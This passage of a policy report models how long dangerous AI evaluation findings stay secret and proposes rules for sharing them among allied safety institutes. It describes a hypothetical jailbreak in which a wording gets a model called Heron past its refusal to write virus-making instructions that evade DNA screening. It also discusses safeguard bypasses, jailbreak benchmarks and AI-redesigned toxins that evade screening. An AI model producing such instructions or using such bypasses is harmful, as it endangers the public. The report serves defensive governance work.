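| 2 | 20 | 36% | 4 months |
| 5 | 2 | 86% | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 2 | 89% | 2.9 years |

Expelling three of the five members raises the chance that the finding stays secret by one percentage point, while denying eighteen of the twenty outsiders access to the model raises it by 51. With these numbers, giving one more outsider access adds as much risk as admitting five more members. Leaks would pose as much risk as rediscovery by outsiders only if each member leaked once every two and a half years.

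However, access seldom stays narrow. If two outsiders have access for the first six months and twenty have it after that, the secret has a 30% chance of lasting a full year, compared with 74% if access stays at two. Six months is a realistic delay before access widens, since open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly that much in cyber work.

The formula leaves out Heron's developer and any company that helps with repairs, which already hold the finding and each add their own leak rate. Even if they made the members' side five times as leaky, the chance that the finding stays secret for six months with twenty outsiders would fall only from 35% to 29%. With two outsiders, it would fall from 86% to 70%, so careful handling helps most while few people can use the model.

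### What two studies found in 2017

The value of 0.1 for r is invented. Software security is the best place to look for a real value, because researchers there record who found which flaw and when. Two American studies in 2017 used such records to inform an argument about spy agencies, which sometimes keep a flaw for their own use instead of telling the manufacturer. Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it.

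*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyzes records of 207 exploits, or attack programs, from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group that writes exploits, which the report calls BUSBY. For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could track how long the underlying flaw stayed out of public view. The average was 6.9 years and the median about five. A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, and another quarter stayed out of public view for more than nine and a half years. The formula assumes a constant yearly risk of disclosure, which fitted the data well.

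They also imagined an agency that checks its stock of flaws once a year and discards those that have become public. In the median year it would lose 5.76% of the stock. If it checked every 90 days instead, it would typically lose 0.87% each time.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's maintainers. Their 2,679 records came from four products, and nearly all concerned serious flaws. Overall, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that sample had only 57 flaws and patchy records. Heartbleed, the most famous OpenSSL flaw of the period, isn't among the duplicates, although Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

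More than 60% of the recorded rediscoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. This is partly because later rediscoveries go uncounted in the study, since people have little reason to report a flaw again once the manufacturer publishes a fix.

The two samples also differ. BUSBY's staff looked for flaws that would be useful in attacks, and counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers mostly pay for reports, and counted anyone who reported a flaw. Part of the gap also comes from how the rates were calculated, and the studies are closer when compared by lifetimes. An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of flaws become public in their first year, more than twice RAND's headline figure of 5.76%. The lower figure is a median across years and comes from a wider set of exploits,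 including some that stopped working only because the manufacturer had rewritten the code.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public, while critics of secrecy worry about rival agencies that find the same flaws and keep them secret. That is what a spy agency fears most, and reports to Google don't capture it either, because neither rival agencies nor criminals file them.

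Both studies measured the combined efforts of everyone searching, so they estimate r·N, not r alone. Excluding OpenSSL, the yearly figures of about 6% to 22% correspond to a combined rate between 0.06 and 0.25. With the same five members, a finding would have had an 84% to 92% chance of staying secret for six months. The example with twenty outsiders is far too pessimistic by the standards of 2017.

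### What AI has done to the rate

In 2026 the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, stopped treating flaws found with AI as secrets. Willy Tarreau, one of the maintainers, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April. About two years earlier, the project's private security list had received two or three reports a week. It now received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Every day the list also received reports of the same flaw from different people, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

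The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a flaw using AI to treat it as public, a rule Willy Tarreau proposed in May. The reason given is that several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that they are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). The maintainers still ask people not to publish the code that triggers the flaw. In the terms used for Heron, they no longer try to hide the basic fact but still try to protect the harmful output.

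The maintainer Jeremy Stanley, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026), was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI model had found. In *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), programmers who maintain the internet's address system warned in May that embargoes, under which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret until the fix is ready, were not holding.

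These accounts probably overstate the average rate. Maintainers notice flaws that are reported twice and hear nothing about those that only one person has found. They are also overworked, and a private list adds to their work. More reports don't always mean more discoveries. ISC, which makes the domain-name software BIND, received 150 reports through one reward programme in about three months, as many as it might normally get in ten years. It had accepted eight and dismissed 134, according to ISC's *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026).

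Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had already found with AI. The best model found 65, and the ten together found 85. The researchers work for AISLE, which has an interest in showing that nobody needs an expensive model. They also told the models which files to examine, which helped them a great deal, so an attacker who had to search a whole program would do worse.

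Models were less able to rediscover flaws in harder targets. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three other models three attempts to find each of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The sample is tiny, and the models are now several generations old.

In November, models still differed widely in their ability to find software flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched the core of Windows for flaws without a list of targets. The best found 116 and the runner-up 56, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. The rate at which an outsider rediscovers flaws therefore depends heavily on which model it can use, and that can change as soon as a company releases a new one.

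Defenders also have less time than they once did between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. BUSBY's programmers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, whereas GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. In 2017, an outsider who rediscovered the flaw in Heron's water controllers would probably still have been weeks away from using it.

### Outsiders who search in the same way

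The formula treats the searches of twenty outsiders as independent, but in practice the outsiders read the same papers, use the same few models and watch one another. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who kept finding flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following their work could see that the scanner was worth searching, so the next discovery there was not fully independent.

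AI makes searches for flaws more alike. *PROBE* (2026) compared flaws AI agents found with flaws people had found in the same software. For a typical type of flaw, separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched each other about six times as much as they matched the human list. A flaw that a person found by an unusual route may therefore stay secret longer than one that Heron found, because outsiders with similar models are more likely to retrace Heron's steps.

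If all twenty outsiders searched the same way, they would succeed or fail together and count as one searcher. The finding would then have a 90% chance of staying secret for six months. Twenty real outsiders would count as somewhere between one and twenty independent searchers. In HoF-Bench, running four different models once each found slightly more flaws than running the best model four times, because the models missed different things.

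Secrecy also ends more suddenly when teams search in similar ways. A flaw may stay secret for months because no available model can find it, and then a dozen teams may find it in the week a better model comes out. An alliance that relied on the average time a finding stays secret would be badly unprepared for this.

### Easy findings and hard ones

A single value of r hides large differences between findings. PROBE had GPT-5.6 Luna search nine times for each flaw on the human list, then checked whether another model found the same flaws. The other model found a flaw 5% of the time when Luna had missed it in all nine runs, and 87% of the time when Luna had found it in all nine. In HoF-Bench, when the models also received a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and none found 11 of the others. Most of the easy flaws were in web programming languages, and most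 of the hardest were in C, which much industrial equipment uses. The flaw in Heron's water controllers could well be one of the hard ones.

These differences raise the share of findings that stay secret. Suppose half of all findings are easy, with r at 0.19, and half are hard, with r at 0.01, so the average is still 0.1. With five members and twenty outsiders, 50% of findings stay secret for six months, compared with 35% if r is 0.1 for every finding. After two years, 27% are still secret, compared with less than 2%, because the hard findings last long after the easy ones get out.

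A finding that has stayed secret for a year is therefore more likely to remain secret than a new one. In this example, 97% of the findings still secret after a year are hard to rediscover. Members would have to be sure that the finding was still secret, though, and a rival who has rediscovered it may not tell anyone.

AISI could use PROBE's result to make an early guess at how long each finding will stay secret. If Heron finds a flaw in the controllers every time it looks, other models of similar strength will probably find it soon. If Heron finds it once in fifty attempts, and only with AISI's special tools, the secret may last until the next generation of models. Allies could share the number of successful runs without revealing the flaw, and use it to help decide how urgently to act.

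### News that something is possible

A public warning raises r because outsiders learn where to look. Suppose the allies announce Heron's ability after three months, and the news triples every outsider's rediscovery rate. With twenty outsiders, the chance that the details stay secret for six months falls from 35% to 13%. With two, it falls only from 86% to 78%, so a public warning does less harm to secrecy when few outsiders can act on it.

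The tripling is a guess, but GCHQ's secret discovery of public-key cryptography suggests the effect can be large. GCHQ's James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Two colleagues devised different practical methods, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974.

In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. They also described a second kind of system that they did not know how to build. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman read their paper, tried to build one, and in the spring of 1977 found essentially the same method as Cocks. Ellis's idea had stayed secret for about six years while nobody outside knew it was possible, but once the idea was in print, outsiders rediscovered Cocks's method within a few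 months.

An IBM finding about how to attack ciphers stayed secret for about sixteen years. Around 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, IBM's engineers worked out differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing how they scramble pairs of slightly different messages. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. They noticed that the American standard resisted it unusually well, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the resistance was deliberate. Anyone could study the cipher throughout those years, but few people outside government had the skill to recognise the clue in its design.

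Both lifetimes are upper limits, because Soviet codebreakers could have made the same discoveries and kept them secret. They also date from a time when only a handful of academics worked openly on cryptography. In 2026, two AI companies separately found weaknesses in common encryption within months of each other.

### The bomb and the Nth Country Experiment

The bombings of August 1945 showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. The same month, the American government published an official history, the Smyth Report. It left out how to build the weapon but described which ways of producing fissile material had worked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

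The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed the American design, which Klaus Fuchs had helped pass to Moscow. The secret would not have lasted indefinitely without that leak. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which was lighter and more powerful, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

Few countries could try to build an atomic bomb in the 1940s, because it took uranium, reactors and enormous factories. Because so few outsiders could search for the secret themselves, a single well-placed spy mattered a great deal. This case belongs in the bottom half of the table, where access is narrow and leaks make up a much larger share of the risk. The Americans also didn't know how little time they had, and an alliance in that position can go on protecting a secret that its rival already has. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before news of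 its detection had reached the analysts, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to measure how hard it was to design a nuclear bomb. It asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to produce a design from public sources alone. Three took part over the course of the project. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists gave them a result. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

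That is roughly one rediscovery every three years for a very small team, or three times the assumed value of r. The team had help that a real country might lack, including answers from Livermore's experts. It also never had to make plutonium, so the result did not mean that any state with three physicists could have a bomb.

### Which parts of the Heron finding would last

Access matters more than membership only for information that outsiders can discover on their own. AISI's testers invented the forty simulated water plants, so r is practically zero for them and the only risk is a leak. This part of the finding is much safer in a smaller group, since the test questions have an 82% chance of staying secret for five years with two members, compared with 61% with five.

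The basic fact that Heron can attack water plants is at the other extreme. Before release, when perhaps two outsiders have a comparable model, it might stay secret for many months. After release, when many customers can test Heron, it could become known within weeks. The elicitation method would probably stay secret somewhat longer, since an outsider has to build equivalent tools first.

How long the attack code stays secret depends on how hard the flaw is to find. If most strong models find it immediately, the Linux maintainers' experience suggests that the secret might last only days. If only Heron can find the flaw, the secret may last until an open-weight model can find it too. It is harder to predict how long the safeguard bypass will stay secret, because published rediscovery studies cover software flaws but not bypass methods.

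The attack code needs to stay secret only until the waterworks have installed a repair. Even with twenty outsiders searching, the formula gives the code a 92% chance of staying secret for two weeks, 84% for a month and 60% for three months. Software on an ordinary computer can often be updated within two weeks. A waterworks that has to shut down a pump and send an engineer to each site may need three months.

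## Whether allies should withhold findings from other countries, and on what terms

A few weeks of secrecy may be enough to repair a water controller, but countries outside the alliance spend those weeks unaware that their own controllers are dangerous. An alliance that withholds AI findings therefore needs a reason that an official in Brazil could accept, as well as one that suits its members. The case for withholding has four premises:

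1. Publishing the finding would help attackers more than defenders.
2. The members can keep it secret for long enough.
3. They can use that time to get the hazard fixed.
4. Other countries can stay safe without the details.

Withholding findings achieves nothing if publishing them would help defenders more than attackers, or if the findings leak immediately. If nobody uses the delay to fix the problems, withholding only postpones the harm. If other countries need the details to stay safe, members may still benefit from secrecy, but it leaves those countries less safe.

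### Who gains from publication, and how soon

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, recently had to decide how much to publish about weak safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each AI system an overall grade for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, but doesn't show each system's results by type of attack or harmful request. The consortium judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, because a published result can't be recalled.

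The main objection to withholding findings is that defenders need the details too, and testers may not know who they are. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that organisations dealing with child sexual exploitation would find some of the withheld results valuable, and MLCommons now expects to publish them. Pradhan (2026), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, points out that Anthropic's Mythos did not create the vulnerabilities it found. A hospital that has not been warned about such a flaw is exposed to it whether or not anyone publishes it.

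This objection holds against withholding a whole finding, but not against withholding only its most dangerous parts, such as working instructions for making a virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study how AI could help make weapons, or publish the results, may accidentally break security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Many researchers therefore test models on harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

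Critics can also point out that secrets about AI get out quickly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders had learned about the encryption weaknesses within two days of the American warning. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, had said in a note added to a 3 December post that a reliable source had told him which widely used algorithm was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense, and his source may be wrong. If the source is right, the governments failed to keep even the algorithm's name secret.

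But knowing the algorithm's name doesn't reveal the method of attack, which has not been made public. Members also don't need to keep a secret forever. The earlier estimate gave attack code an 84% chance of staying secret for a month, even with twenty capable outsiders searching, and a month is long enough to update most ordinary software. A secret is much less likely to last long enough when the repair takes years, as replacing old encryption can.

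### Whether anyone will use the time

OpenAI and Anthropic defended their cryptography research partly on the ground that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act", in a joint statement published by Anthropic. But some allies might prefer to exploit a weakness. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the public about security flaws that the government finds. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the new weaknesses and had been using them. There is no public evidence that it had, but in 2014 Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had exploited the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. The agency denied the report.

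An AI developer also holds the finding, and its customers want a safe product, which makes it harder for an intelligence agency to leave a flaw in Heron unrepaired. This helps less with the water controllers, which Heron's developer doesn't make. The premise is only convincing if the alliance makes someone responsible for arranging each repair by a deadline, and that person doesn't work for an agency that might want to use the flaw.

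Soghoian expects a rushed replacement of encryption to cost far more than a planned one, and thinks it might take down important systems. This supports a period of secrecy if repairs begin during it. If repairs wait until the public warning, defenders lose time they could have spent preparing.

The premise about protecting other countries seemed fairly sound in December, because anyone could adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing the weakness. European authorities joined the American call for upgrades the day after it came out, according to Times of Suriname's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats*, and Germany's cyber agency agreed that there was no immediate threat.

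European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information from the United States, according to a Politico story summarised in Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to get the most important information late. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reports that conflicting warnings also unsettled financial markets.

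One argument for withholding details from other countries is that they don't need them if someone else can make the repair. When a model runs on its developer's computers, a better safeguard reaches customers in Brazil as soon as it reaches customers in Boston. The argument fails for an open-weight model, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. It also fails when local engineers must make the repair themselves and need to know what is wrong to do so.

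### Supporters and critics

Some support for secrecy comes from outside the Five Eyes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of an international conference in Singapore, says competitors have a mutual interest in some testing for dangerous abilities, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports similar views from a workshop of specialists, who wanted to share broad conclusions widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Each audience's access would depend on its clearance or legal duties.

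Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and institutional lessons with the whole International Network by default. They would withhold results on an unreleased model until its launch, then decide case by case whether to share them. This gives secrecy a natural point to end, although some findings, such as a method for producing a virus, would be no less dangerous after the launch.

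In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes the usual security argument for staged release, which is that defenders should get a dangerous model first so they can fix the flaws it finds. He also warns that everyone outside the small group of American developers now has to reckon with losing access. These points are in tension because defenders outside that group may need early access as much as those inside it.

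Most critics from other countries have complained about access to models, not about secret test results. But access affects who has findings, because a country that can test Mythos can produce its own. In April, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, asked about "all the countries that didn't get access" in an interview with Fortune (2026) and objected to private individuals deciding the fate of everyone's infrastructure. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) described Europe's exclusion as a possible security risk. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to use its market, regulatory and intelligence power to get Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe.

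India's government sought access to Mythos to protect critical infrastructure, but *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (Prakash, 2026) called dependence on proprietary models for national security an unacceptable supply-chain risk and favored open-source tools. On this view, better American warnings would not solve India's problem, because India would still depend on a foreign company and a foreign government.

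Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues more broadly that poorer countries feel the consequences of advanced AI early but have little say in how to manage them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also reports worries about a global gap in access.

Anthropic later widened its scheme for using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* reports that the scheme came to include India, Japan, South Korea, several European countries, the rest of the Five Eyes, and NATO. A company therefore gave a dangerous tool to partners in countries that do not all belong to one intelligence alliance. But the article names no country in Africa or Latin America. Such access can also end easily, as the American order in June showed.

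### What secrecy costs

Withholding a finding most directly harms people who use the same model without a warning. If AISI tells only four other governments that Heron helps people make a virus, a Brazilian university has no reason to restrict Heron in its biology laboratories. A Brazilian official who later learns that five governments knew may also be less willing to report Brazil's own findings to them.

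Secrecy also lets errors go uncorrected. Thurnherr worries about a "research monoculture", in which institutes rely on shared results instead of checking them independently. A small alliance is especially likely to overlook things it should test. AISI reports that, in an international exercise, AI agents' safeguards were marginally stronger in English than in other languages. That was a small set of tests, but a group of five mainly English-speaking countries could easily overrate a safeguard that fails in another language, such as Portuguese.

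Outside scientists can't correct a finding they aren't allowed to discuss. In the encryption case, as Soghoian understands it, those who know the details had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. Academic cryptographers had said little in public about the undisclosed research. MLCommons took a better course by showing outside experts its preliminary results, and its plan for withholding some of them, before publication.

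The third drawback is suspicion that safety is a cover for commercial or military advantage. Prakash's title expresses it bluntly. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, lists unpredictable American policy among the barriers to closer cooperation with Europe. Even a mistaken suspicion can do damage, because officials in Delhi may ignore a warning about Heron if they think it is meant to slow India down.

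Recent news will encourage such doubts. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the government is using secret findings to stop dangerous releases, as the third premise requires, but outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped the right ones.

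### Terms for an agreement

These costs rule out keeping whole findings secret indefinitely, but not a short delay in sharing the parts that would most help an attacker. An agreement could include seven terms that allow this delay and limit the damage to outsiders. Most of these terms have a precedent, though none of the precedents was designed for products sold worldwide.

| Term | What has a precedent | What would be new |
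|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | American law permits certain nuclear exchanges with a qualified ally | A specific power to share AI findings, including company secrets |
| Scope set by part | Intelligence agencies mark separate paragraphs; MLCommons publishes grades but withholds details | An agreed default for each of a finding's six parts |
| Company consent | AISI already tests under contracts, and the 2024 memorandum respects them | One consent that covers every member, with an exception for urgent danger |
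| Onward-sharing levels | In 1950 Britain and the United States could approve a project for release to a named country | A basic warning for every country where the model is on sale |
| Release date | Software researchers often agree to wait for a repair before publishing | A date based on how soon outsiders will probably rediscover the finding |
| Warnings without details | The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued one in June | Minimum contents, and delivery to all affected governments at once |
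| Withdrawal of access | The nuclear treaty requires a year's notice and continuing protection of shared secrets | A right to finish a test and to keep receiving warnings |

Laws on sharing findings should be permissive. Each legislature could allow its testing institute to send specified findings to the others, without making all such information secret from the moment it exists. Companies also need protection. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling feared that firms would suppress useful information if disclosing it exposed them to lawsuits. A law could bar the use of a developer's report as evidence against it but leave the developer liable for the harm itself, so that developers couldn't escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

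Members would normally disclose the basic fact and a rough score. They would keep the test questions private for as long as the test is in use, and restrict the elicitation method and the safeguard bypass for a limited time. They can release attack code once everyone has repaired the flaw it exploits, but they should keep instructions for making a virus restricted even after an outsider has found them, because other would-be attackers may still lack them.

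Developers would consent before the test begins, in contracts that name every member that may receive the results. A company could ask for time to repair a fault but could not veto a warning about an imminent danger. AISI has no power to impose these terms, so a developer might refuse it access to the model. The terms would work much better if the American government also asked for them, since developers want good relations with Washington more than with London.

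Membership of an intelligence alliance is a poor test of who should receive which findings. The agreement could have four levels of access: first, the developer and the members' cleared testers; second, technical bodies elsewhere that meet the same security rules; third, an official contact in each country where the model is on sale; and fourth, the public. Japan's AI safety institute could reach the second level without Japan joining the Five Eyes. Brazil would start at the third, with a right to a basic warning that no member could block.

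In biology, access to some sensitive findings already depends more on a reader's purpose and competence than on nationality. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed them. The researchers had privately worked on a repair with companies that screen DNA orders. They left the most sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva that decides who may see it.

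The release date matters most, because without one a temporary secret easily becomes permanent. Time-limited embargoes are normal in security research. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic in June told the designers of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, about a weakness, briefed governments and industry, and then coordinated its publication with a NIST mailing list. Many software researchers give the manufacturer 90 days before publishing.

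For AI, a fixed period would often be too long or too short. Members could instead agree to publish a warning before the chance that the finding is still secret falls below 80%. At the rates assumed in the earlier estimate, five members would have about 39 days if twenty outsiders could test the model, and almost nine months if two could. They would publish sooner if the repair was finished or an outsider found the problem. The 80% threshold is a choice and the rates are guesses, so a second team should review each date. Even if the date is rough, a government that wants more time would have to explain why.

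The order of events matters too. Since a public warning speeds up rediscovery, the developer should repair the safeguard first whenever it can.

A useful warning would identify the model, the general kind of danger, who needs to act and what they should do. The Five Eyes agencies' June warning, reported in The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity*, was too general to help anyone decide whether to restrict Heron. Guidance from the International Network, published by AISI, says that non-specialists should be able to understand the key elements of an evaluation report, and the same standard would suit warnings.

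Members would also need to account for the findings they withhold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of public disclosure after an outside review: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Every six months, an alliance could publish the number of findings it was withholding and how many of them were past their release dates. This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker but would let outsiders see whether members were releasing findings on time.

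A member that loses access to models should still protect the material it has, finish any test it has started, and receive warnings about products on sale in its territory, but it should lose its accounts and technical permissions promptly. Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence", in which an outside tester's access lasts longer than it should, among seven security risks, and they recommend time limits on access. Their work, which Google supported, is about private testers, but the risk is the same for a government institute.

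The United States would probably resist the release date and the guaranteed warning more than the other terms, because both limit its discretion over American products. It might accept them in return for better secrecy in the first few weeks. Without these two terms, countries outside the alliance would get little more than a promise that the allies are dealing with the problem.

### A virus finding under four sets of rules

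Suppose the AI model Heron has been on sale worldwide for two months and runs on its American developer's computers. AISI finds a wording that gets around Heron's refusal to discuss dangerous viruses. Heron then writes instructions for making one, including advice on ordering the DNA without alerting suppliers. Specialists judge six of the twenty sets of instructions workable. AISI has a contract with the developer. Outsiders have not yet found the bypass.

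The nuclear treaty does not cover viruses, so AISI could not send anything under it. The table therefore assumes that the two governments had extended the treaty to biology. For the Five Eyes, the table assumes that British officials have classified the finding and sent it through an intelligence channel, where the 1961 security agreement protects it. Day 0 is the day AISI confirms the result.

| Who learns | Nuclear rules, extended to viruses | Five Eyes rules | 2024 memorandum | Proposed terms |
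|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The bypass, if Britain chooses; CAISI could not pass it on without British consent | The bypass, once the company has cleared staff or Britain declassifies it | The bypass, probably at once, through AISI's contract | The bypass on day 1 |
| CAISI | What both governments judge necessary, with no deadline | Whatever Britain marks for release to it, perhaps within days | The fact and score, and more if laws and the contract allow | All it needs to repeat the test, on day 2 |
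| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Nothing, unless Britain tells them separately | Whatever Britain marks for them, perhaps within days | Nothing under this memorandum | The same as CAISI, if their testers meet the security rules |
| Japan | Nothing, unless Britain tells it separately | Nothing, unless Britain approves | Nothing under this memorandum | The fact, score and advice by day 14, and more if its institute qualifies |
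| Brazil | Nothing, unless Britain tells it separately | Nothing, unless Britain approves | Nothing under this memorandum | The fact, rough score and advice by day 14 |
| The public | Nothing | Perhaps a general warning | Whatever AISI decides to publish | A specific warning by day 39 |

The nuclear rules would protect the instructions best, but they are limited to defence plans, so CAISI could not simply help the company rewrite a safeguard.

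Under the Five Eyes rules, more governments would learn of the danger quickly. Because Britain originated the finding, it could also approve a version for Brazil, but it wouldn't have to. A cautious official might restrict the whole report because one page contains instructions for a virus, and then Brazil's government wouldn't even learn that Heron's safeguards had failed.

The memorandum would probably get the bypass repaired fastest, because AISI deals with the developer directly, but it would be a much less reliable way to inform everyone else. Canada might hear through its own partnership with Britain. Australia signed a memorandum with Britain in May that covers information about emerging AI abilities and risks, according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (2026). The public might never hear about Heron's virus instructions, since AISI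 published nothing in 2024 about its biology tests of two leading models.

Under the proposed terms, AISI would give the developer the exact wording of the bypass on day 1 but share the virus instructions only with the few specialists who have to judge them. CAISI would repeat the test from day 2, partly to catch any mistake in AISI's work. By day 7 a trusted biosecurity body would tell DNA suppliers what kind of order to look for, without explaining how to make the virus. If the developer blocked the bypass on day 10, customers in every country would get the better safeguard at the same time.

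Official contacts would receive the basic warning by day 14 even if the developer was late. This would increase the risk of a leak, but a Brazilian laboratory could at least restrict Heron while it waited. The public warning would follow by day 39 at the assumed rates. AISI would review the elicitation method after six months and could publish the old bypass once it no longer worked on Heron or on similar models. AISI would not set a release date for the virus instructions.

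If the White House asked the developer to end AISI's access on day 5, the proposed terms would still let AISI finish its work and check the repair on day 10. Under the memorandum, AISI might have to check the repair through an ordinary subscription, and could easily miss that a slightly altered version of the old wording still got past it.
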